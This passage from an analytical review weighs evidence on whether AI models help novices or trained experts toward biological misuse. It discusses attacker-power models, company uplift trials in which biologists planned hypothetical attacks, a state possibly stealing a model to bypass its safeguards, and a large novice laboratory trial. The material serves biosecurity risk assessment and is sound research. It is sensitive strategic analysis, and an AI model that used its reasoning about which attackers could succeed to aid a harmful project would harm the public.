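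Their evidence is mostly a count of people. American institutions awarded an estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter iGEM each year. They also mention amateurs who work in community laboratories or build their own, including teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

The degrees show that the skills are common, but graduates had years of courses and supervised practice, so their number is weak evidence of how fast an untrained person learns alone. The iGEM students also had help. Jefferson and colleagues found that senior academics typically give the teams considerable guidance, and that students with biological training still tend to do most of the daily laboratory work. In one team, members kept to the procedures they had already mastered because teaching someone else would have taken too long. This weakens iGEM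 as evidence about beginners, who often did not do the work even with teachers at hand.

The amateurs are better evidence, because some of them have neither a degree nor a supervisor. Even so, when Jefferson and colleagues looked at do-it-yourself biology in 2014, its main organisation had over 2,000 members worldwide, but far fewer regularly did experiments. Some of them worked in home laboratories with household tools and second-hand equipment, but most used shared laboratories where others could help. Anyone trying to cause harm would have to avoid some of those people or deceive them.

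Equipment is another difference. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that suitable laboratories are expensive to set up and run, and hard to acquire without being noticed. They also give the reply that many people already have access to such laboratories, and that some harmful projects may not need them.

### From single techniques to a finished project

Someone who can perform every technique may still fail to finish a project. Suppose a beginner carries out each of 20 routine steps correctly 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing all 20 is about 36%. Halving the error rate raises it to about 60%. But at the original error rate, a beginner who notices every mistake and can repeat each failed step once has about a 95% chance of finishing.

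This arithmetic partly supports Jia and colleagues. It suggests that recognising common failures, which they say takes weeks to months to learn, matters more than a very steady hand. If many procedures also tolerate small errors, as they say, the true figures would be better still. Their case is weaker for failures that the beginner cannot see or that no document covers. Whether a project can be finished with basic skills depends on how often such failures occur in it, and neither the table of learning times nor the number of graduates shows that.

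Jia and colleagues answer that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. Most of their case rests on this premise, which is also the hardest part for an outsider to check, since a full public demonstration would be dangerous. They write about using biology to cause harm, which is a lower bar than Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's mass-casualty standard. Both sides could be right if basic skills are enough to cause some harm but the largest harms require years of collective work.

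The premise may also become truer over time. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, then at the American research centre for synthetic biology, described the field as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes a dilemma for biologists who promise that engineering will make their work easy. If they succeed, outsiders may find the work easy too. If tacit knowledge remains important, outsiders pose less danger, but the biologists have achieved less of what they promised. Participants in Jefferson and colleagues' workshop expected standard parts and machines to reduce the need for craft in some stages, while other stages become more complex and demand new skills.

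Jia and colleagues' figures are most persuasive about people who already have some training. A country that trains more than 100,000 biology graduates a year cannot rely on inexperience to stop them. If basic skills are enough for some kinds of harm, attacks must be rare in large part for other reasons, such as how few trained people want to commit one, how hard the materials are to get and how likely a plotter is to be caught. AI could still help a trained person with the parts of a project that lie outside their training.

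## The case that it depends on who is acting

According to the third position, whether AI gets someone past the physical barriers depends on who is acting. A lone novice has to overcome all four barriers, while a trained biologist already has much of the hands-on skill, and a state can pay for equipment, staff and years of work. The barriers are lowest for states, though the Soviet programme shows that even states struggle with them.

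### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Sandberg and Nelson turned this idea into a mathematical model in *Who Should We Fear More*. It follows an attacker from intention to a biological event through a chain of N steps. Each attacker has some amount of power, a single number that stands for resources and ability. Sandberg and Nelson assume that power follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. They also assume that the chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the number of successes to expect from actors with power x is

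n(x) × s(x)ᴺ

where n(x) is the number of actors with that much power and s(x) is their chance of passing one step.

Some invented numbers show how the two factors compete. Suppose that 10,000 weak actors, 100 trained ones and one state each make a single attempt:

| Actors | Chance of passing each step | Expected successes, two steps | Four steps | Eight steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 weak | 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 0.0001 |
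| 100 trained | 0.5 | 25 | 6.25 | 0.39 |
| One state | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

With two steps, most successes come from the weak actors, because there are so many of them. With four steps, most come from the trained actors, and with eight, the state has the most. Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern in their model of biological attacks. The likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

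Steps are seldom equally hard, and the hardest one limits success the most. Suppose the two-step project gains a third step, which weak actors pass once in 1,000 tries, trained actors once in ten and the state nine times in ten. The expected successes become 0.1 for weak actors, 2.5 for trained actors and 0.8 for the state, so this one step shifts most of the danger from weak actors to trained ones. Montague (2023) points out this sensitivity in a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, but also describes them as finding most of the danger among weak actors, which is the reverse of their main result.

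AI could change these numbers in two different ways. If it handled one of the four steps for everyone, the weak actors' expected successes would rise tenfold, from 1 to 10, while the trained actors' would only double, to 12.5, and the state's would hardly change. If it instead helped only people who can tell good advice from bad, and raised the trained actors' chance at each step from 0.5 to 0.7, their expected successes would rise from 6.25 to 24, and the weak actors' would stay at 1. The dispute over novice and expert uplift is largely about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

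A single number is a crude measure of an actor's power. It doesn't fit Aum Shinrikyo, which had plenty of money but lacked know-how, or a skilled researcher without a private laboratory. The formula also counts successes without accounting for the damage each would do. It leaves out motive too, and a state that could pass every step may have good reasons never to try.

### Whose uplift matters more

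In 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that AI had not significantly raised the share of novices who completed a set of laboratory tasks. Some critics replied that novices were the wrong people to test. People who know a field can ask precise questions, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one, so they should benefit from a better model first. By the time novices can finish demanding laboratory work with AI, people with some of the training will long have been using it to solve the problems that held them back. A company that waits for novices to succeed would therefore recognise the risk late.

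The critics also point out that past attackers, including some of Aum's members, had training. The FBI concluded that a senior scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the letters that killed five people in 2001. In a passage quoted in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, write that the focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves state and terrorist-group threats "dangerously under-examined".

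One reply is that there are far more novices. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the risk to poorly resourced actors. Its author thinks technological limits are the main reason bioterrorism has been rare, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology became widely available.

Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they had the means. That makes 300 people in a population of 300 million, but 0.2 among 200,000 holders of biology doctorates. The doctorate-holders would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same danger. If success takes four equally difficult steps, they would reach that ratio by being a little over six times as likely to pass each one. With two steps, they would need to be 39 times as likely to pass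 each one, which is impossible if novices pass each step one time in ten.

The comparison also leaves out everyone in between. At the 2022 rate, a decade of American biology graduates would outnumber those doctorate-holders by more than six to one. Many of these graduates have basic laboratory skills but large gaps elsewhere, so AI may make the most practical difference to this group.

Trained people are also more visible. They tend to work in institutions, among colleagues who might notice something odd, and investigators have a shorter list of suspects after an attack. But a laboratory job also gives them an innocent explanation for having the skills and equipment. Visibility probably deters some experts from trying but does less to stop one who has already decided to.

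Part of the disagreement comes from confusing who gains the most from AI with who would succeed first. A novice might improve enormously with AI and still fail, while an expert might need only a small improvement to succeed. Novices could therefore show the greatest uplift in a test even if experts were the first to become dangerous.

### What trained people can plan with AI

In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, its best model at the time. Graders marked their written answers out of ten. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant,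 so the study is only weak evidence that experts gain more. GPT-4 is also now far behind the best models.

Anthropic, another AI company, has since run smaller trials with much better models and reported them in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model's abilities and safeguards. In one series, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background wrote complete laboratory plans for a demanding virology task. Graders scored each plan and checked it for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

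The people who used Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 scored 1.97 times as high as those who had only the internet, as Anthropic reported in that model's card. The same ratio had been 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although the time allowed differed between trials. The Opus 4.5 trial had ten people with AI and 11 without. In April 2026, Anthropic added results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, with a new internet-only group of just six:

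| Who wrote the plan | Number | Days allowed | Average critical failures out of 18 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | not stated | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than the internet-only group, but none of the plans was complete. The best plan had two critical failures, and 10 of the 12 had at least four.

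Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic said it would treat a doubling of the score, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, as an important signal. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed doubling the score. Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which would have met the earlier threshold of 4.5, but by then Anthropic was using a threshold of 1.8 for a notable result. The stricter threshold is defensible because a single critical failure is enough to ruin the work. But someone who read only the later card would not learn that the model had passed a level Anthropic once considered important.

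The last row of the table is some evidence against the view that experts get more out of AI. Mythos Preview working alone, with some extra tools, did about as well as biologists who were using it. The biologists' training seems to have added little to the written plan, at least on a task outside their speciality. It could still add a great deal in the laboratory, where someone has to notice when a step goes wrong.

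Anthropic gave ten biologists with doctorates up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a hypothetical catastrophic attack. Outside graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In a separate exercise with specialists in virology and weapons defence, most of those who took part produced plans that they thought had only narrow gaps. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have. That is plausible, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the specialists rated their own plans and outsiders rated the biologists'. Anthropic also assumes that such specialists could find a credible plan without AI, so their success does little to show that the model helped them.

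### Specialists and generalists

Later tests gave more mixed results. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos 5 in which five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, planned a hypothetical attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In a separate chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three participants had only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better, and across its chemistry tests Anthropic found that people with more expertise benefited more from the model. The chemists' plans looked plausible on paper but depended on solving physical and scaling problems that the model could not solve.

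The results of a defensive exercise suggested the opposite. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three specialised in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three generalist teams scored higher than every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days to produce without AI.

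Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 with two specialist and three generalist teams, and published the results in a card in September 2026. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the generalists' plans. Specialists were still slightly better at spotting technical details that the model had missed.

Neither exercise had a group without AI, so neither can show how far apart specialists and generalists would have been without it, although seven of the nine participants who answered a question about this in the second exercise thought the task would have been impossible without the model. More importantly for the argument about novices, every generalist had a doctorate in biology. The results suggest that AI can help a scientist work in a neighbouring field, which is a much smaller step than turning a beginner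 into a scientist.

The expert reviews of Mythos 5.1 fit this reading. Biology specialists gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in adjacent fields. Users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Reviewers of Mythos Preview also felt that AI helped most in the areas they knew least about, but one warned that people may simply miss errors outside their own field.

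Anthropic relies heavily on these judgements in its risk assessments. The company asks whether a model could replace the scarce specialists that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. It decided that Mythos 5 could not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances of success. For anyone worried about expert uplift, this matters more than whether the model can replace a specialist. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the corresponding decision for Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on exercises with human experts and non-experts. Small panels and differences in how people use the model could therefore affect the result.

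Access to the models also depends on who is acting. When Anthropic released version 5.2 in November 2026, it offered the public Fable, which had strong biology safeguards, and let biomedical research organisations apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). This policy makes sense if most trained users have good intentions, but it relies on vetting to exclude the few who do not. States may be able to bypass vetting. Anthropic thought a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the model.

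### Plans are not laboratory results

All these trials graded documents. Anthropic warned that written plans may be a poor guide to what happens in a laboratory, and that even a plan with a perfect score would leave work that is difficult for experts. The scores could also understate what a trained person can do. Participants had hours or days to finish a plan and never saw whether it worked, whereas an expert in a laboratory could find and correct some of the mistakes.

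By mid-2026, the public laboratory trials had tested only novices, and nobody appeared to have published one that compared experts with and without AI. Experts vary widely. A researcher with three years of laboratory work and a professor with 20 may both hold doctorates, so chance differences between small groups could easily hide the effect of AI. A crossover trial would reduce this problem by comparing each person with themselves. Every expert would do one task with the internet alone and another with both the internet and AI, and half would use AI first. The tasks would have to be well matched in difficulty, and experts' time is expensive. Anthropic says it is supporting longer studies of how hands-on skill affects the risk.

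## What happened when novices took AI into the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial with novices took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues, most of them from the research nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to teach themselves some molecular biology. In this randomized controlled trial, chance decided which 77 people could use AI and the internet and which 76 could use only the internet.

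### Eight weeks without a teacher

Most of the participants were undergraduates. Half had backgrounds in biological subjects and about a third in other sciences, engineering or mathematics. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods, though they were probably better prepared for this kind of work than most of the public.

The study ran for 39 four-hour sessions, a total of 156 hours. Hong and colleagues set five tasks that together model a workflow in viral genetics: a warm-up exercise, three core tasks and a follow-up. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to find suitable procedures themselves and pick what they needed from a list that included irrelevant materials. They received safety training but no other laboratory instruction. They could not ask for help by email or on forums, and they were not allowed to study at home.

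The AI group could choose among the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, so such blocking cannot explain the results. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, and the scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Kathleen Vogel, who with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had interviewed former weapons scientists, sat on the advisory board. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

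### Nine people finished

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so, and five without it. The success rates for the separate tasks come from the trial paper and from a summary for general readers, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
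| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Follow-up | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in the laboratory) came closest to significance, with a P value of 0.059.

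Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap in cell culture success was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% for the AI group against 62.5% for the other group (P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks, and with four comparisons, chance alone would produce a P value that low at least once about one time in ten. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so AI probably did help.

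The core tasks also provide a small test of the model that multiplies the chances of success at each stage. One of the two harder core tasks was open only to participants who had succeeded at cell culture, so anyone who completed both harder tasks had completed all three. If success at one harder task were independent of success at the other, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual rates were 5% and 7%. Nine people are too few to prove much, but the higher rates are what one would expect if people who get through one hard stage are more likely to get through the next.

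### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The P value for the main measure was 0.759, which means that if AI had no effect, the AI group would still do at least this well compared with the internet group about 76% of the time. It is not the probability that AI made no difference.

So few participants finished that the data fit a wide range of effects. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. Two more finishers would have put the AI group ahead, but it would have needed 13, against the internet group's five, to show a statistically significant benefit.

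The trial was therefore likely to miss anything but a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like theirs would detect the effect only 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would detect it 73% of the time. A new trial would need more than 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

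Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Their result surprised many experts. It is good evidence against an effect that large, but weak evidence that AI made no difference. The trial would probably have missed a doubling of a small chance of success, which would still double the expected harm.

### Progress short of the finish

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at how far everyone got. They divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. The completion rate was higher in the AI group for every step except the final one of the second core task.

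A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the steps are not independent. A person who completes the fifth step of a task has normally completed the first four, and the same people attempted all the tasks. A few unusually able or persistent people in one group could therefore put it ahead at almost every step. A statistical model that allows for the order of the steps gave more cautious results, with a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

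Another analysis pooled all five tasks, so that results on one could inform the estimates for the others. It suggests that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered measure, although it uses far more of the data. A modest benefit seems the best guess, but no benefit is also quite possible.

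Small gains at each step could add up to a large one overall. Suppose a project has ten steps and AI raises the chance of passing each from 0.75 to 0.80. The chance of completing all ten would rise from about 6% to 11%. The gain at any single step would look unimportant, and the trial would probably not detect the near-doubling at the end. The results don't show that this happened, and the AI group had one fewer finisher, but small gains at each step are compatible with no visible difference at the end.

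Between the second week and the eighth, participants in the AI group came to think AI had helped them less, while those in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching a demonstration may teach some laboratory skills better than text does. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about the value of seeing somebody else succeed, but it also shows that a learner no longer needs a willing colleague to demonstrate.

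### How well people did without AI

More than half of the internet group managed cell culture with neither a mentor nor AI. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard for novices, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells by eye from a mentor. The result is good evidence for Jia and colleagues' view that beginners can pick up many laboratory skills within weeks.

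The rest of the table gives more support to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Fewer than one participant in five completed either of the other core tasks, even though the trial removed several of the barriers a covert actor would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain any materials. They also did the tasks separately and never had to combine the results into one project. The trial therefore tested planning and hands-on skill but barely tested access, physical integration or organisation.

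A real project would therefore probably have a lower success rate than the trial. But a determined person could take much longer than eight weeks and study in the evenings, which would raise the success rate with or without AI. The effect on uplift is less clear, because extra time would let people learn to use AI better but would also let people without it catch up.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, argues in a commentary for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that establishing this baseline was one of the trial's main achievements, because experts had disagreed about what novices could do. He also warns that the trial may understate how much the models could help, since many participants may have been slow to learn to use them. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. This explanation is plausible but has little direct support in the data, because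 participants who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were not significantly more successful at cell culture.

### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at the Los Alamos laboratory, which now also studies biological risks. The researchers asked ten employees without laboratory experience to carry out a common procedure that takes about three days. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five only the internet.

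| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tests confirmed the intended product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

All three comparisons favour AI, but the samples are tiny. Even if AI had no effect, a result at least as favourable to the AI group as three against one would occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the second attempts do not show what people could have done alone.

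Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their procedure was too easy to reveal much uplift, since most people could complete it without AI. Hong and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their core sequence was too hard. A task that nearly everyone or nearly no one completes is a poor test of what AI adds, and the right difficulty is hard to choose before seeing novices try.

The Los Alamos researchers conclude that such studies should put detailed observation ahead of statistical tests. Observation can show how AI helps or misleads people, which a success rate cannot. In early runs, for example, a version of ChatGPT that used voice and video often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. But a risk assessment also requires a reliable estimate of how large the effect is, and ten people are too few to provide one.

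An earlier controlled laboratory trial by Anthropic with eight people found no evidence of uplift, according to a comparison of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). With so few people, the result is almost no evidence for or against uplift.

### The British findings

The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, is more worrying. It describes a study in which people without expertise wrote plans for a demanding virology procedure. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan compared with those who used the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

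Transformer's news report *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* described this as making success "almost five times more likely", but the 4.7 figure compares odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 5% of the internet group had written a feasible plan, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 20% with AI, or four times as likely. If 50% had done so, it would mean about 82%, or only 1.6 times as likely. The effect is large in both cases, but without the success rates nobody can calculate how much more likely AI made a feasible plan.

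The Institute scores such plans from one to ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential part is missing. It then had some plans carried out in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. This makes the scores more credible, but it does not show whether the people who wrote the plans could carry them out, because a skilled scientist may succeed with a plan that its author could not.

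The Institute also reports that beginners in its own laboratory studies managed difficult tasks with help from a large language model (LLM), and that people who used the model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. It doesn't give the number of participants, a success rate or a comparison group, but says it hopes to publish more of this research.

Reported without a comparison group, this finding is compatible with Hong and colleagues' result. Four of the novices in their study completed the core sequence with AI, so Hong and colleagues could also have reported that novices succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI. That would have been misleading, because five novices succeeded without it. When the UK government announced the report, it went further and said that AI was helping non-experts with laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". That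 claim needs a comparison with people who did not have AI. The Institute may well have one, but its brief account of the laboratory studies does not include it.

Any link between heavier AI use and success is also hard to interpret. Persistence could produce both, because people who keep working on an experiment have more occasions to ask questions and more chances to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong one.

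### Much larger gains at the keyboard

Results differ for work done entirely on a computer, which researchers call in silico. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Most sets had questions with fixed or short answers, and two required longer work with software. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

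Ten of the participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each usually did one of the longer problems, either with or without AI. Scores rose about fourfold on the set where AI helped most, so the typical gain was probably smaller than the overall figure suggests. But there is little doubt that AI helped, since people with it did significantly better on nearly all the tasks.

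Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. AI models working alone often beat the novices with AI, so the novices were evidently not using the models as well as they could have.

The most important difference between computer and laboratory tests is how much the result depends on the person. Someone answering a question on a computer can score higher by passing on what the model says without understanding it. In a laboratory, the person has to act on the advice, notice whether it worked and describe any problem well enough to get useful help.

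The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) compares Hong and colleagues' trial with Zhang and colleagues' study and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Both studies relied largely on models from the first half of 2025, so newer models cannot explain the difference. But the ratio of the two headline figures is not a measure of the physical barrier, because one figure compares the accuracy of answers, the other compares the completion of tasks, and the studies had different participants.

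Room for improvement also matters. Scores can rise fourfold only if people without AI get a quarter of the marks or less. In the laboratory trial, 55% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even perfect help could not have doubled the rate. But this limit does not explain the result for the core sequence, where 93% of the internet group failed, which left plenty of room for AI to help.

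The core sequence is harder to reconcile with the computer results. If chances at successive stages multiply, quadrupling the chance of a sound plan would quadruple the chance of finishing. The laboratory trial makes a fourfold gain very unlikely, so AI probably helped much less with planning in the laboratory than the test scores suggest. One possible reason is that the internet group had eight weeks to find a workable procedure, and many may have found one without AI. Another is the frequent bad advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the participants' conversations.

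### The missing trials of 2026 models

AI models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. According to METR, AI companies released four new leading models during Hong and colleagues' trial. The AI group had access to GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days, so the results mostly reflect models that are now about a year and a half old.

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released that year. The AI company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the closest equivalent, a small trial in which novices wrote laboratory plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. They used either Reflection's Beam model or Kimi K3, another company's model. The results were not statistically significant, and because both groups had AI, the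 trial could show only whether Beam helped more than an existing model. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

The same month, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of how well AI systems interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. The test is closer to bench work than textbook questions are, because real data include ambiguous images and failed experiments. But no novices take part, so the test cannot show whether better interpretation leads to more successful experiments.

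Trials are scarce more because of the time they take than because of their cost. Hong and colleagues' trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, whereas companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti considers comparable to the cost of developing a leading set of biology test questions. He proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from any particular release, and using them to check whether the quicker tests are still informative. On that schedule, at least two more would have been due since the summer of 2025.

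## Whether poor advice or unskilled hands caused the failures

A novice who fails in the laboratory may have followed a bad plan or carried out a good one badly. The difference matters because a new model can correct bad advice for all its users as soon as it comes out, whereas each person has to practise to gain manual skill. The results of Hong and colleagues' trial may already be out of date if bad advice caused most of the failures, but they should hold for longer if unskilled hands did. That may not be much longer for a determined individual, since Jia and colleagues estimate that basic manual techniques take only days or weeks to learn.

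The second core task is the best place to look for an answer, because it began with a choice of materials that participants could work out entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 85.5% of the AI group and 58.5% of the internet group would complete this task, but only 16% and 18% did.

### Where the AI group lost people

Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials for the task, and 56 of them requested the correct ones, according to the trial paper. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so at first choosing the materials seemed easy and hands-on work seemed to have stopped the rest.

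Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, compared these figures with the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several alternatives, with the correct ones among them, and then used the wrong ones. The researchers therefore recoded everyone according to what they used in their last attempt:

| Stage | People remaining | Share of those at the previous stage |
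| --- | --- | --- |
| In the AI group | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used a correct selection | 33 | 55% |
| Also chose a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the task | 12 | 41% |

The original coding implied that 12 of 56 people, or 21%, succeeded at the hands-on stage. The new coding implies 12 of 29, or 41%.

Of the 65 people in the AI group who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 used a wrong selection or method, and 17 had a workable plan but could not carry it out. Bad plans were the most common problem, but most people with a workable plan also failed, so hands-on work remained a serious obstacle. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and succeeded at the 41% rate of those who actually had one, about 25 would have completed the task. If instead everyone with a workable plan had succeeded, 29 would have completed it. By this count,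 the two obstacles were about equally important.

Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent mistakes, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong answers on this task. Some bad plans may still have come from participants who misunderstood or ignored a correct answer. The AI group made its first requests sooner than the internet group, but by the original coding both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

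Bad AI advice could explain why AI failed to help with this task, but it cannot be the only reason participants failed, because the internet group had no AI and also did far worse than expected.

### Who ended up with a workable plan

The estimate of 25 successes may be too high because it assumes that the 31 people with unworkable plans would have done as well in the laboratory as the 29 with workable ones. Choosing a workable plan took careful reasoning or skilful use of the models, and people who are good at either may also do laboratory work more carefully. The trial provides some evidence of this link, since people in the internet group who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The estimated association in the AI group was almost as large but not statistically significant.

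If the 31, with correct plans, had succeeded half as often as the others, the number of successes would have risen from 12 to about 18. If none of them had succeeded, it would have stayed at 12, and the hands-on success rate for all 60 would have been 20%, almost exactly what the original coding implied. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how these people would have done, and say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%".

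Coding people by their last attempt could also misidentify why they failed. Suppose someone started with the right materials, mishandled them, and then switched to the wrong ones. The new coding would record a bad plan, although unskilled hands caused the first failure. Conversely, someone who found a workable plan only in the final week would have had little time to practise. Their failure would look like a lack of skill, but better advice at the start might have prevented it.

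Better plans for this one task would probably not have changed the trial's main result. On the most generous assumption, the number of people finishing all three core tasks would have risen in the same proportion, from four to about eight in the AI group. That is more than the internet group's five, but well short of the 13 needed for a statistically significant benefit.

Results on the third core task point more towards hands-on difficulties. Staff supplied most of the specialised materials, so choosing them was a smaller part of the work, but only 14 of the 53 people in the AI group who succeeded at cell culture completed the third task. Bad advice may also have contributed, and people who were slow at cell culture had less time left, but the reanalysis of the second task does little to explain these failures.

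Participants preferred YouTube to any single AI model, which also suggests that many of them lacked manual skill. However, the AI group divided its use among models from three companies, so AI as a whole might have ranked higher than any one model did.

### Whether better models would have helped

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made. The newer models also handle poorly written questions much better, which may matter even more to novices, who often do not know what to ask. The researchers infer that a new trial could find greater uplift.

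This inference is reasonable, but no published laboratory trial has yet tested it with novices. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, warns against reading too much into tests of this kind. Her example is that a model's ability to find errors planted in published laboratory procedures is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. Similarly, a model that now gets the 2025 questions right removes one cause of failure, but its users may run into others.

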